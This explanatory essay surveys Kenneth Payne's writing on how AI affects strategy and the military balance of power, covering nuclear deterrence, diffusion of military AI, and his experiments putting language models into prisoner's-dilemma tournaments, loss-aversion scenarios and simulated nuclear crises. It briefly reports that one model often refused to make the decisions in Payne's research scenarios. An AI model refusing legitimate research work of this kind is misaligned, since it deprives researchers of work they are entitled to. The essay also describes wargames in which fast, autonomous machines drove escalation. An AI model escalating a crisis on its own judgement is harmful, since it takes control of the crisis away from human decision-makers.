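# Kenneth Payne on AI, great-power competition and the balance of military power

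## Payne's work and his case that AI changes strategy

Kenneth Payne is Professor of Strategy at King's College London. He is a political psychologist who studies how leaders and groups think and make decisions, and applies this to war. Since the mid-2010s, much of his writing has been about artificial intelligence (AI) and how it will affect military power among states. He told the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, in November 2021 that he comes from a Royal Air Force family, left academia near the end of his doctorate to become a journalist, and returned around 2011 to write about minds and strategy. He describes his turn to AI as an accident.

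Payne has written four books on strategy, two of which deal with AI. *Strategy, Evolution and War* (2018) traces strategy from apes and early humans to intelligent machines. *I, Warbot* (2021) is about how AI will change strategy, and *The Economist* named it a book of the year. According to the King's College London page *Professor Kenneth Payne*, he has advised the British and American governments and appeared before parliamentary committees in Britain and the Netherlands. He is also a Senior Associate Fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

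### The concepts

Payne uses standard terms from strategic studies. Tactics concerns how to fight a particular engagement, while strategy covers what to fight for, by what means, and how the opponent will respond. The balance of power is how military strength is divided among states, and whether any one of them can dominate the rest. It depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is whether the technology of the time makes attacking or defending easier.

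New technology can also set off a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself frighten others into arming too. As Payne told the Carnegie Council, a state invests because it fears what its rival has or may acquire. The rival sees this and does the same, and they are soon in an arms race. AI makes the problem worse because it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Payne's example is an algorithm that can spot a tank in a forest and, after retraining, a tumour on a mammogram. A government watching a rival's AI industry grow will struggle to tell how much of it serves the armed forces.

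Second-strike capability means nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate. A state that has it can deter a much stronger enemy, since even a successful surprise attack would bring devastating retaliation. Britain's deterrent rests entirely on submarines, so Payne says the question for Britain is whether anyone can find the submarine. He worries that AI could help do this because it is good at picking patterns out of noisy data. The United States has nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air, and he sees no near-term threat to its ability to retaliate.

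### AI and nuclear weapons

Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the journal *Survival*, compared AI with nuclear weapons, which an earlier generation of strategists had called revolutionary. He found that both grew out of decades of expensive research, gave a few states a large advantage, and raised hard questions about control and the end of the world. But he noted that the bomb came from secret state programmes with one purpose, whereas companies and universities do most AI research and like to publish it. Nuclear research also allowed a partial line between civilian and military work, because a weapon needs specially enriched fuel, warheads and missiles. Payne sees no such line in AI, since software that decides well under uncertainty is useful to both hospitals and generals.

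Payne cares most about the psychological difference. He disagrees with Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, who apparently declared on hearing of the atomic bomb that everything he had written was obsolete. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the stronger case for a nuclear revolution. He argued that once both sides had secure second-strike forces, the loser of even a limited war could annihilate the winner, so war between nuclear powers became very unlikely. Payne accepts that nuclear weapons made punishment far more potent, but leaders still had to guess at each other's intentions, bluff, and worry about being misread. In the 1950s and 1960s, some theorists hoped to replace this guesswork with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. But Payne reads the records of the Cuban Missile Crisis as showing frightened people working out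 what to do as they went.

Payne argues that AI changes strategy because it takes some decisions away from human minds. A machine does not tire, feel fear or have prestige to defend. He calls AI a more radical change than nuclear weapons because it is the first non-biological intelligence to shape strategy since the human mind took its modern form, which he dates to some 100,000 years ago.

Payne does not assume that the change is for the better. Anyone who delegates a task runs the risk that it will not be done as they wanted, and war increases that risk because people often learn what they want, and how badly, only after fighting begins. This leaves open whether a machine should act on what its commanders wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what it predicts they will want, and each choice could lead to different targets. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, observed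 that real wars stay limited partly because the people fighting them have limited aims. A machine that misjudges those aims might escalate well past them.

Payne has a case for ranking AI above nuclear weapons if the measure is who makes the decisions. Jervis used a different measure, whether great powers still dare to fight each other, and on that there are decades of evidence about nuclear weapons and very little about AI. Payne's ranking also requires machines to get close to the decisions that matter, but in 2018 he expected their immediate role to be tactical.

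Payne then makes four claims about strategy in the article. AI will change power balances, because a small lead in the speed and accuracy of decisions may bring dominance in battle. It will change the risks of using force, because a state that fears casualties can send machines instead of soldiers. It will favour the offence, because it is fast and precise and lacks the human tendency to cling to what one already has. And it will apply at every level of violence, from a skirmish to a nuclear exchange, without a taboo like the one that sets nuclear weapons apart.

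### Whether old theories still apply

It is noticeable that Payne states these claims about a revolutionary technology almost entirely in old terms. In 2024 the *RUSI Journal* took up the question of whether the old terms will do. Payne, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Frameworks and the Geopolitics of AI*, considered whether AI is transformative enough to require a new understanding of international relations, and whether theory can keep up with the technology well enough to help policymakers. The opening piece was by Payne, in *The Geopolitics of AI*, on what existing theories can contribute. The replies approached the matter from quite different sides: Watts, in *Why International Relations Scholars Should Approach AI with Caution*; Schwarz, in *On the Transformative Power of AI in/for International Relations*; and Amuso, in *Do We Really Need International Relations Theories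 to Plan for AI?*

In the last reply, *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, Burton defends the existing theories. Realism, which treats states as rivals for power and security, already includes the concepts of the security dilemma and the balance of power, and Burton sees no reason to discard either. Liberal theories explain how institutions and shared rules might contain the risks. Critical theories draw attention to who benefits from talk of existential threat, which Burton thinks helps generate funding for new military AI projects. He complains that scholars of international relations read too little outside their field. Computer scientists, for instance, have written extensively on data poisoning, the practice of corrupting the data a model learns from, but almost nobody has studied its political causes and consequences.

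Other evidence suggests that Burton's view is common but not settled. In *AI Technologies and the Field of International Relations*, Ingvild Bode reviewed the literature and found that most of it relies on established concepts, with the balance of power among its four main themes. But when RUSI brought ten scholars together in November 2023, their positions ranged widely between "no new framework needed" and "new framework needed". According to *Disruptive Technologies Workshop* (Hüsch, 2024), some thought AI merely amplified existing power dynamics, at least for now. Others replied that earlier inventions replaced motor skills, while AI replaces cognitive ones. One participant pointed out that companies, not states, own the development of AI, which fits poorly with theories built around states.

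Burton's defence assumes that technologies operate within human and political systems that scholars already understand fairly well. That assumption works for a faster missile or a better sensor, but less well for a machine that helps decide whether to go to war. Much therefore depends on whether machines can help make that decision competently, and Payne has changed his mind about this.

### From tactician to strategist

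In 2021 Payne thought that machines lacked a kind of creativity that strategy sometimes demands. Salisbury (2021), in *Warbots*, her review of his book *I, Warbot*, explains his reasoning through three kinds of creativity distinguished by the philosopher Margaret Boden. Machines excel at exploring a defined space of possibilities. They can seem to combine ideas in new ways, though they are only searching faster than people can. The kind they lack is the ability to transform the space itself. The book also imagines a joint team of human and machine decision-makers, the "Universal Schelling Machine", named after the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling. Salisbury found that this idea left more questions than answers, such as whether the people would trust the machine too much or too little.

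Payne's other reason was that strategy depends on understanding what others think and intend. In *Minds Make Strategy*, Payne (2021) argued that AI does not try to understand other actors. He thought it could still predict events in "toy universes", even one as complex as poker, but was much less able to gauge intentions in the open-ended world of strategy. He told the Carnegie Council that AI was a brilliant tactician but a poor strategist, "for now, at least", and that he expected people to keep a part in strategic decisions for the rest of his lifetime.

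Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changed the situation. In 2023 the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, collected short statements from Elefteriu, Payne and others in *Artificial Intelligence*. Payne described two simultaneous trends, the use of AI in tactical activities and its increasing use for strategy, first in simulations and then to inform real decisions.

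By 2024 he was writing about machines that infer intentions. In an essay for Engelsberg Ideas, *Will machines make strategy?*, he describes asking a language model about a Russian invasion of Ukraine. The model's training data stopped in the summer of 2021, months before the invasion of February 2022. In nine of ten attempts, it rated an invasion "likely", which Payne gives as a probability of 60 to 79 per cent. It also cited Vladimir Putin's sensitivity to slights and his secrecy, and disputed parts of a psychological portrait by the Russia specialist Fiona Hill. Payne's explanation is that language carries a model of the world and of other people, so a machine that masters language gains some insight into minds. He concludes that humans are "no longer the sole strategic intelligence in town", though he denies that such machines are conscious and hopes that nobody will hand geopolitical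 decisions to them.

The Ukraine exchange is suggestive, but it is one case, and Payne knew how it had turned out. Nine matching answers out of ten show that the model was consistent, but not that its probabilities are reliable across many crises. The essay is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 article, which treated machines as free of human biases and based part of its claim that AI favours attack on this. In the essay, Payne reports that language models have absorbed some human psychology, including a tendency to become more prejudiced after prompts that express anxiety. If so, a strategist built on a language model may reintroduce some human weaknesses.

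Hunter and Bowen (2024), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that command requires abduction, reasoning from scraps of evidence to the best explanation, whereas machine learning works by induction, generalising from past cases. They say that more data or computing power cannot turn induction into abduction, and they apply this to tactical command as well as strategy, so they disagree even with Payne's 2021 position. A model that offers an explanation of Putin's conduct at least appears to be performing abduction, though even a plausible explanation may be a pattern borrowed from what analysts had already written.

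Payne then ran experiments with Baptiste Alloui-Cros of Oxford using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores 3; if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but over many rounds the other player can punish it.

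Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments between language models and classic strategies such as Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase successful players multiplied while weak ones died out. The models made 31,949 decisions and gave a written rationale for each.

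The researchers varied the probability, *p*, that a match would end after any given round. Consider an opponent that never forgives a defection. Ignoring the 30-round limit on matches, constant cooperation earns 3/*p* points on average, while constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 4 + 1/*p* in total. Cooperation is the better choice only if *p* is below one half. A player that understands the game should therefore behave quite differently when *p* is 75 per cent than when it is 10 or 25. The newer models from Google and OpenAI differed sharply on this point:

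| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini (Google): share of moves that were cooperative | OpenAI's model: share of moves that were cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini took over two thirds of the population in the 75 per cent tournament, and OpenAI's model was extinct by the third phase. Anthropic's Claude, which played in only one tournament, was the most forgiving. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these persistent habits "strategic fingerprints". They argue that models trained on the same literature would not play so differently if they were just reciting it, and that the rationales show real reasoning about time and about opponents. In one case Gemini cooperated because it had miscalculated the expected length of a match as four rounds, when the true figure was 1.33. They conclude that language models are a new form of strategic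 actor.

The results are interesting but support a narrower conclusion. The researchers ran each condition once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The models' different strategic fingerprints could come from how companies train them to behave rather than from strategic reasoning. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when each round had a 75 per cent chance of ending the game, which looks more like a trained disposition than a plan. Gemini's switch to defection is better evidence of adaptation, although defecting is also the standard textbook strategy for a game that will probably end at once. In the main tournament, where the chance of ending was 10 per cent, a simple program that estimated its opponent's strategy grew from two copies to seven, ahead of both language models. The language models were small, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and are now well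 out of date, so their errors are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The larger problem is that a game with two moves and a known scoring table is the kind of toy universe in which Payne had always expected machines to do well. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes his next experiment, which put more recent models into simulated nuclear crises.

Which of Payne's views is right matters a great deal for the balance of power. If AI is only a good tactician, a state with better systems will win more engagements, but its leaders must still judge what to threaten, when to fight and when the other side will give way. A weaker state with shrewder leaders could offset some of that advantage. If AI can improve those judgements as well, the state with better systems also gains an advantage in deciding whether and how to fight. The 2018 article already envisaged an "oracle" that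 would test leaders' favourite theories and find an enemy's vulnerabilities. In the tournaments, however, the trusting style that did well in long matches was fatal in very short ones. This suggests that a government with an excellent model might still receive bad advice, because the model's habits suit a different sort of contest from the one the government faces.

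## Whether AI concentrates military power or spreads it

The most far-reaching claim in Payne's 2018 article is that AI could quickly give one state a commanding military lead. Others expect the technology to spread too fast for that, or to perform worse than the armies buying it hope. Payne and these others disagree partly about what wins battles and partly about how quickly rivals can copy one another. There is now a good deal of evidence on the second question.

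### The argument for a decisive lead

Payne expects a force with good AI to outclass older military systems in combat, because it can scout, manoeuvre and deceive better, then concentrate quickly and strike precisely. When both sides have AI, he expects even a small edge in quality to be decisive, and thinks the distinction that matters is "between the best algorithm and the rest". Nuclear weapons are different, since even a crude arsenal like North Korea's can deter a much more sophisticated enemy.

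Payne expects few states to keep up, because good AI is technically hard to copy and experts are scarce. He thinks the United States, Europe "and perhaps China" are likely to gain. A small lead might grow if the better AI improves faster than its rivals. Power could then shift with unprecedented speed from several states to one.

Payne qualifies this argument. A state that perfects one approach to AI may have only a temporary advantage before a rival overtakes it with a better approach, although a big enough lead might prevent other approaches from catching up. Nuclear deterrence would limit what the leader could do, unless its AI could also prevent retaliation. Payne also fears that not knowing before a war whose AI is best will encourage brinkmanship and miscalculation.

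This uncertainty may weaken the argument more than Payne allows. A state can coerce others with its lead only if they believe the lead exists, and rivals cannot inspect each other's algorithms as easily as they can count aircraft carriers. A state with a real advantage might therefore find that nobody defers to it until a war reveals that advantage.

### A worked example

The article does not explain exactly how a small edge becomes dominance, but a simple model offers one answer. The example is an illustration and is not Payne's. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle in which every unit can fire at every enemy unit. Each side then loses units at a rate equal to the number of enemy units multiplied by the enemy's kill rate. If *A* and *B* are the numbers of units on the two sides, and *a* and *b* are their kill rates, then

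d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout the battle. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength is its kill rate multiplied by the square of its numbers.

Suppose each side has 100 units, and better AI gives one side a kill rate of 0.11 against the other's 0.10. The constant is 1,100 − 1,000 = 100. When the weaker side has no units left, 0.11 × *A*² = 100, so the better side has about 30 survivors. A 10 per cent difference in quality produces total defeat because every unit the weaker side loses also reduces the fire it can return.

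But the weaker side needs only about 105 units to draw level. The same calculation for other differences in quality gives:

| Advantage in kill rate | Survivors on the better side, if both start with 100 units | Units the weaker side needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 100.5 |
| 10% | 30 | 104.9 |
| 50% | 58 | 122.5 |
| 100% | 71 | 141.4 |

In the model, when numbers are equal, the side with even a 1 per cent edge in quality wins outright, which supports Payne's claim. But his claim assumes "other things being equal", and in the model a modest difference in numbers cancels a much larger difference in quality. The model leaves out terrain, surprise and supplies, and real commanders usually retreat before they lose everything. AI might also bring far more than a 10 per cent advantage. A tenfold kill rate would force the weaker side to field more than three times as many units, which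 it could perhaps afford if they were cheap drones but not if they were fighter jets.

### Winners and strugglers

By 2021 Payne had a more detailed idea of who would gain. He told the Carnegie Council that he expected the winners to include some large players, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, as well as small, technologically advanced countries such as Singapore, Israel and Australia. Horowitz (2018) had already named the same three small countries in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, partly because rich countries with few potential recruits have good reason to replace soldiers with machines.

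Payne expected large armies that rely on manpower and industrial-era equipment to struggle, particularly where the army also has an important social role. His examples were Egypt, Nigeria, Iraq and perhaps Turkey. In 2018 he had named a shortage of expertise as the obstacle, and he now added the nature of the army itself. The categories are not clear-cut, since Russia also has a large industrial-era army, and Turkey was already exporting armed drones by 2021, although human pilots flew them remotely.

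### China and the American lead

Payne told the Carnegie Council that he was also not sure China could compete with American innovation in the long run. He said China had money, researchers, plenty of data and a government willing to use AI for security, and had gone a long way by emulating others. American AI, in his account, had grown out of a mixture of government funding, venture capital, universities and start-ups, and a culture that valued individualism and nonconformity.

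Five years later, the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked at models that anyone can download and run. For each one, he counted how many days had passed since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it still led the open-weight models, but the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

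Other measures put open models a little further behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Since developers cannot see private test questions, public scores probably make open models look better than they are. American companies may also have stronger unreleased models.

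These figures weaken Payne's doubt but don't refute it. A country that consistently catches up a few months later may still be imitating, and the top model on Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.2, is American. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin finds it hard to believe that China mostly copies, given that researchers there publish over 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. Graylin adds that the American company Cursor built a coding model by adapting an earlier version of Kimi, so each country borrows from the other. Either way, the balance of power depends more on how long rivals take to match an idea than on who had it first.

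Computing power is a better reason than culture to expect the American lead to last. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Segal adds that if AI continues to need enormous amounts of energy, chips and capital, and also begins to improve itself rapidly, countries behind the two leaders may never catch up.

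A lag of a few months could also come to matter more than it does now. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind the best closed models, which can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. That ratio follows if the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If it doubled every two months, the same lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long. Faster progress could therefore widen the gap in ability even if the lag stayed the same, much as Payne feared when he wrote that a marginal advantage might accelerate.

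### How military AI spreads

Horowitz, an American political scientist, argues that first-mover advantages in AI may not last. He compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which have many uses, rather than to a weapon. In his theory of "adoption capacity", a military technology spreads quickly if it is cheap, has commercial uses, and does not force armies to reorganise. Few states have copied stealth aircraft, which are expensive, complex and purely military. Railways spread quickly because merchants wanted them, so no army could keep its advantage for long.

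AI has several features that help a technology spread. Companies profit by copying each other, and published research makes this easier. Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, but running it takes much less. If the AI that armies need resembles commercial AI, Horowitz expects many countries to compete, as they did over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century.

He did not claim to know that this would happen. Software that coordinates a whole battle has no obvious civilian equivalent, and military systems need extra protection against hacking and deception. If such systems matter most, or if only the richest countries can afford the computing power, the leading military powers will extend their lead. Horowitz and Payne therefore disagree more about where useful military AI will come from than about combat. Commercial companies have supplied at least some of it so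 far. Segal notes that Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, supported American military operations in Iran.

Even when militaries have the same technology, some use it better. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but treated it mainly as a source of spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had a better idea of how to combine them. Horowitz thinks the leading military power is most at risk of this kind of failure, because it has the least reason to question its methods.

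The United States may already have this problem. Graylin cites reports that American forces planned the Iran operations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model about 20 months old, because approval for national security use can take more than a year. If so, a three-month lead in the laboratory means little. A rival that was three months behind but could approve a model in six months would field the same capability after nine months, while the Americans were still waiting for approval. Graylin believes China faces fewer delays, which is plausible, but gives little evidence.

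A state can use autonomous weapons without a leading AI industry, as Russia has done. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drones flew beyond their operators' control and used AI to find their targets, which were fuel canisters. One miscalculated its flight path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three civilians. Moffett calls this the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians.

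Recognising a fuel canister is a narrow task that does not require one of the world's best models, and a state can put software that does it on cheap, expendable aircraft. This fits Horowitz's suggestion that AI could make quantity important again, with swarms of cheap machines threatening a few expensive ones. Lanchester's law also favours the side with more units in this situation. More than four years after Russia's full-scale invasion, neither side had turned its use of AI into victory. But neither builds the world's best AI, so the war does not directly test Payne's claim.

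### Whether AI works in war

An army can acquire excellent AI that still performs badly in combat, for reasons Lindsay (2023) gives in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. In his account, today's AI automates prediction, using known information to fill in what is missing. To be useful, it needs good data and human judgement about what to aim for and what to risk. Business can supply both because laws, technical standards and shared expectations make commercial life fairly regular. Both are harder to get in war, because wars are rare, enemies deceive each other, and people on the same side often disagree about what they are fighting for.

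Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that favour machine learning, drawn from work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include clear goals, plenty of examples and an environment that changes slowly. He finds that war meets almost none of them, except perhaps a tolerance for error. If AI makes war faster, it undermines one of these conditions. He therefore expects AI to be most useful in routine work such as logistics, administration and intelligence analysis.

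He also points out that the enemy will adapt. A machine gun would be invaluable against ancient spearmen, but few people still fight with spears now that machine guns exist. An enemy facing superior AI can corrupt its data, prolong the war, attack civilians, or move the fighting to places the system wasn't trained for. This seriously weakens the idea of a decisive lead, because the side with the best algorithm may have an advantage only in the kind of battle its enemy has decided to avoid.

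Events since 2023 have partly supported Lindsay. He expected military AI to fall short of its promise, as it had for 50 years. But Moffett reports that an American system called Maven has helped generate over 1,000 targets a day. With its help, American forces bombed more targets in 100 hours than the coalition against Islamic State had in over six months. However, compiling target lists is closer to office work than to combat, and it depends heavily on good records. On 28 February 2026, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 156 people. An American inquiry found that the military's data still listed the school as part of a neighbouring compound, although the two had been separate for years.

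Lindsay's argument also partly supports Payne. If AI depends on good data and stable institutions, rivals that lack them cannot catch up simply by downloading the software. The advantage from AI might be smaller than Payne expected, but harder to copy.

### Having AI and having the best AI

Payne's own statements on this point are in tension. In 2018 he argued that high barriers would stop most states from imitating the leaders. In 2021 he told the Carnegie Council that AI would be "around abundantly", and that a single upload could turn a human-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. This is part of why he doubts that arms control can work. It is not obvious why so few states would benefit from AI if it is abundant.

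One answer is that ordinary AI systems may be everywhere while one or two states keep the most advanced. Payne seems to have had something like this in mind, because in the same interview he described a cutting edge that is "always receding away from you at pace". A state that catches up with today's AI would soon need to catch up again.

This makes the two claims consistent, but the argument then depends heavily on the gap between the best AI and merely good AI. In early December 2026, any government could download a Chinese model that matched the best publicly available American model of three months earlier. A decisive lead would require those three months, plus whatever the companies have not released, to outweigh larger numbers of drones, better training and faster procurement. There is no direct evidence that they would, because no two advanced AI powers have fought a war.

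There may also be no such thing as the best AI. Payne himself observes that AI is not a single, clearly bounded thing like a nuclear weapon, and that a state may be ahead in some applications and behind in others. One country might be better at finding submarines and another at guiding drones, which would make power less likely to pass suddenly to one state.

The distinction is most convincing when it separates the leading powers from everyone else. Nigeria can download Kimi as easily as Australia can, but it would still need computers to run the model, secure networks, reliable military data and officers willing to change how they work. The United States and China both have most of these. A lead of a few months between them looks like a weak basis for dominance, unless AI starts to improve so quickly that a few months make an enormous difference.

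## Whether AI favours attack and rewards striking first

A lead of a few months would be worth more if AI made attacking easier, because the leader could use it before rivals caught up. Payne argued in 2018 that AI would favour the offence. The attacker chooses when and where to fight, and he thought this initiative alone might overwhelm a defence once machines were fast enough. He also thought AI would remove a psychological advantage that defenders have long had.

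Clausewitz held that defence is the stronger form of war, and that an offensive eventually passes a "culminating point" at which the attacker's advantage runs out. Payne attributed part of this to loss aversion, the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. People also gamble more when losing than when winning, so a defender will run greater risks to keep a province than an attacker will to seize it. Payne assumed that machines did not share these tendencies, so an AI would attack with as much resolve as it defended.

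This argument is about the offence-defence balance. First-strike advantage, the gain from attacking or escalating before the opponent does, can exist even where defence is strong. Payne notes that nuclear weapons heavily favour the defence, but only if they survive a first strike. A state that doubts its weapons will survive has a reason to use them early.

### Loss aversion in machines

In *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested the psychological assumption on language models. He adapted experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people take more risks when they feel they are losing. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with and without extended reasoning. He left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often refused to make the military decisions.

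In one scenario the model leads State A, and troops from State B have moved into a border region that State A claims. The model can negotiate and receive 0.5 points of territory for certain, match State B's forces for a 50 per cent chance of 1 point, or launch a full offensive for a 25 per cent chance of 2 points. Every option is worth 0.5 points on average, so a player who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer one. The scenario has two versions, one describing the threat of a permanent loss of territory and the other an opportunity to gain some. Each model answered each version 25 times.

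| Scenario | Chose a risky option when facing a loss | Chose a risky option when facing a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Border dispute | 75% | 32% |
| Disputed islands | 76% | 45% |
| Trade route | 12% | 18% |
| Sports final | 92% | 11% |
| Business merger | 34% | 38% |
| Career change | 12% | 57% |

In the border and island disputes, the models took many more risks when the text described a loss. They still chose the full offensive only once in over 700 decisions across the three English-language international scenarios. Describing a loss had little effect in the trade and merger scenarios and the opposite effect in the career scenario. When Payne restated the problem in mathematical symbols, GPT-4o and o3 nearly always answered that the options were equal. He concludes that the models acquired the bias along with human language.

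The border result may have another explanation. The loss version says that the land rightfully belongs to State A, while the gain version invites State A to exploit the crisis and expand. In one answer, o3 favoured matching State B's forces partly because this was legally defensible as self-defence. A model that treats defending territory as more legitimate than seizing it would give similar answers without any loss aversion. The mathematical version cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it kept the distinction between losses and gains but removed the story. The effect should therefore disappear whether it comes from everyday language about loss or from ideas about who owns the land. The size of the bias is also uncertain. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) cites work by Ross and colleagues, who found reduced biases in GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

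Payne's 2018 assumption may still hold for the software that guides a drone, since there is no obvious reason why it would be loss averse. But leaders decide whether to invade a country or how long to hold a province, and if they take advice from language models, that advice may be loss averse too. In that case, defenders would keep much of their psychological advantage.

Loss aversion can also encourage attack. In Payne's border dispute, a model facing a loss risks sending troops to confront an occupying army. Governments may likewise gamble on an offensive to recover territory they believe they have lost, and in many disputes both sides believe they have lost territory.

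### Speed, numbers and hiding

Payne's argument about initiative doesn't depend on psychology, but defenders can use fast machines too. Kallenborn observes in *Swords and Shields* that most autonomous weapons so far have served tactical defence. Mines are a simple example. More advanced systems shoot down missiles approaching a ship or vehicle, and react so quickly that they reduce the benefit of surprise. Some autonomous weapons are used to attack, such as loitering munitions that hunt for air-defence radars, and a defensive weapon can also protect an invading army.

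Kallenborn thinks the overall effect will depend on which applications matter most. Swarms of cheap drones might overwhelm air defences, but AI can also improve those defences. Defensive weapons are likely to be cheaper because they don't need to move and can be designed for a known battlefield. Defenders can also alter the surroundings to confuse an attacker's sensors. But Kallenborn, like Payne, thinks wars may be easier to start when machines replace soldiers.

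In a report for the American research organisation RAND, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine how AI could change four military competitions. Two of them, quantity against quality and hiding against finding, bear directly on Payne's argument. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises one of the report's examples, in which 300 advanced jets, each nine times as lethal as an enemy drone, fight 950 drones. Under Lanchester's square law, the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left.

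The RAND researchers estimate that a Chinese J-20 jet costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. A state could buy about 1,400 robotic fighters for the price of 300 J-20s, well above the 900 needed for parity in the example. The lower cost helps whichever side can bring the larger force to battle. An attacker could use that force to saturate a defence, while a defender could use it to make an invader's losses too high.

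The findings on hiding challenge Payne more directly, because speed and precision are little use against a target an attacker cannot find. Heitzenrater and colleagues imagine "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when satellites are not overhead. They argue that the hider has a mathematical advantage because combining reports from many sensors into one accurate picture is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every case quickly. But this concerns the hardest cases, and an attacker may need only a good enough guess. Better concealment would also help an attacker hide preparations for a surprise assault.

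A third competition, between attack and defence in cyberspace, may shift in the defender's favour. Today an attacker needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code. If AI writes software with fewer flaws, attackers will have less to exploit. But the AI systems that monitor a network can also become targets.

### Finding nuclear weapons

Concealment matters most for nuclear forces. Submarines and mobile missiles can retaliate because an enemy does not know where they are. In 2018 Payne imagined shoals of underwater robots at bottlenecks in the ocean, detecting submarines from tiny distortions in the earth's magnetic field. He thought AI would make a successful first strike more likely against small arsenals, and perhaps against larger ones.

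A simple calculation, which is not Payne's, shows why the number of launchers matters. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each hidden launcher, and each attempt is independent. The chance of destroying all of them is 35 per cent if there are ten and 0.5 per cent if there are fifty. But the attempts might not be independent, because a breakthrough in detecting submarines could expose a whole fleet. Having different kinds of launcher therefore gives a state extra protection.

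Payne told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that if he were planning Britain's long-term deterrent, he would consider adding missiles launched from aircraft or land. He said he did not know whether anyone could find a British submarine, because the answer was secret. He thought North Korea had even more reason to worry, because AI might be able to find and destroy its few missiles. He was not worried about the United States in this way.

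His view of North Korea seems to conflict with his 2018 remark that even its crude arsenal could deter a more sophisticated enemy. Both can be true if an attacker can never be sure of destroying every warhead. Kallenborn doubts that the ocean will become transparent soon, because an attacker would have to manage an enormous sensor network and then strike every submarine it found.

The danger can arise even if the technology does not work. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), experts convened by RAND warned that AI could lead countries to believe their nuclear forces were vulnerable. A government that believed this might build more weapons or prepare to fire at the first warning of an attack, even if its submarines were as well hidden as ever.

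### The 2020 wargame

Uncertainty about a rival's machines could also make a crisis more dangerous. Payne told the Carnegie Council about a RAND tabletop exercise in which the United States and its allies confronted China in East Asia. The human players imagined that AI systems were helping both sides make strategic decisions. Each side combined people and machines differently, and neither knew exactly how much the other relied on its machines. As Payne remembered it, players assumed that the enemy's system was more autonomous and more likely to escalate, so they escalated first.

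RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) emphasises a different cause, the speed of autonomous systems, which it reports led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines in order to signal resolve. The researchers suspected that machines would be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

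If speed is the problem, governments could require machines to wait for human approval. If uncertainty is the problem, a government would also need to convince its rival that it had imposed such a rule, which the rival would find hard to verify. The game is weak evidence for either explanation, since it shows only how some people expected machines to change a crisis.

### Simulated nuclear crises

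In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads to State Beta's 347. State Beta had stronger conventional forces, with 140 army divisions to State Alpha's 16. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

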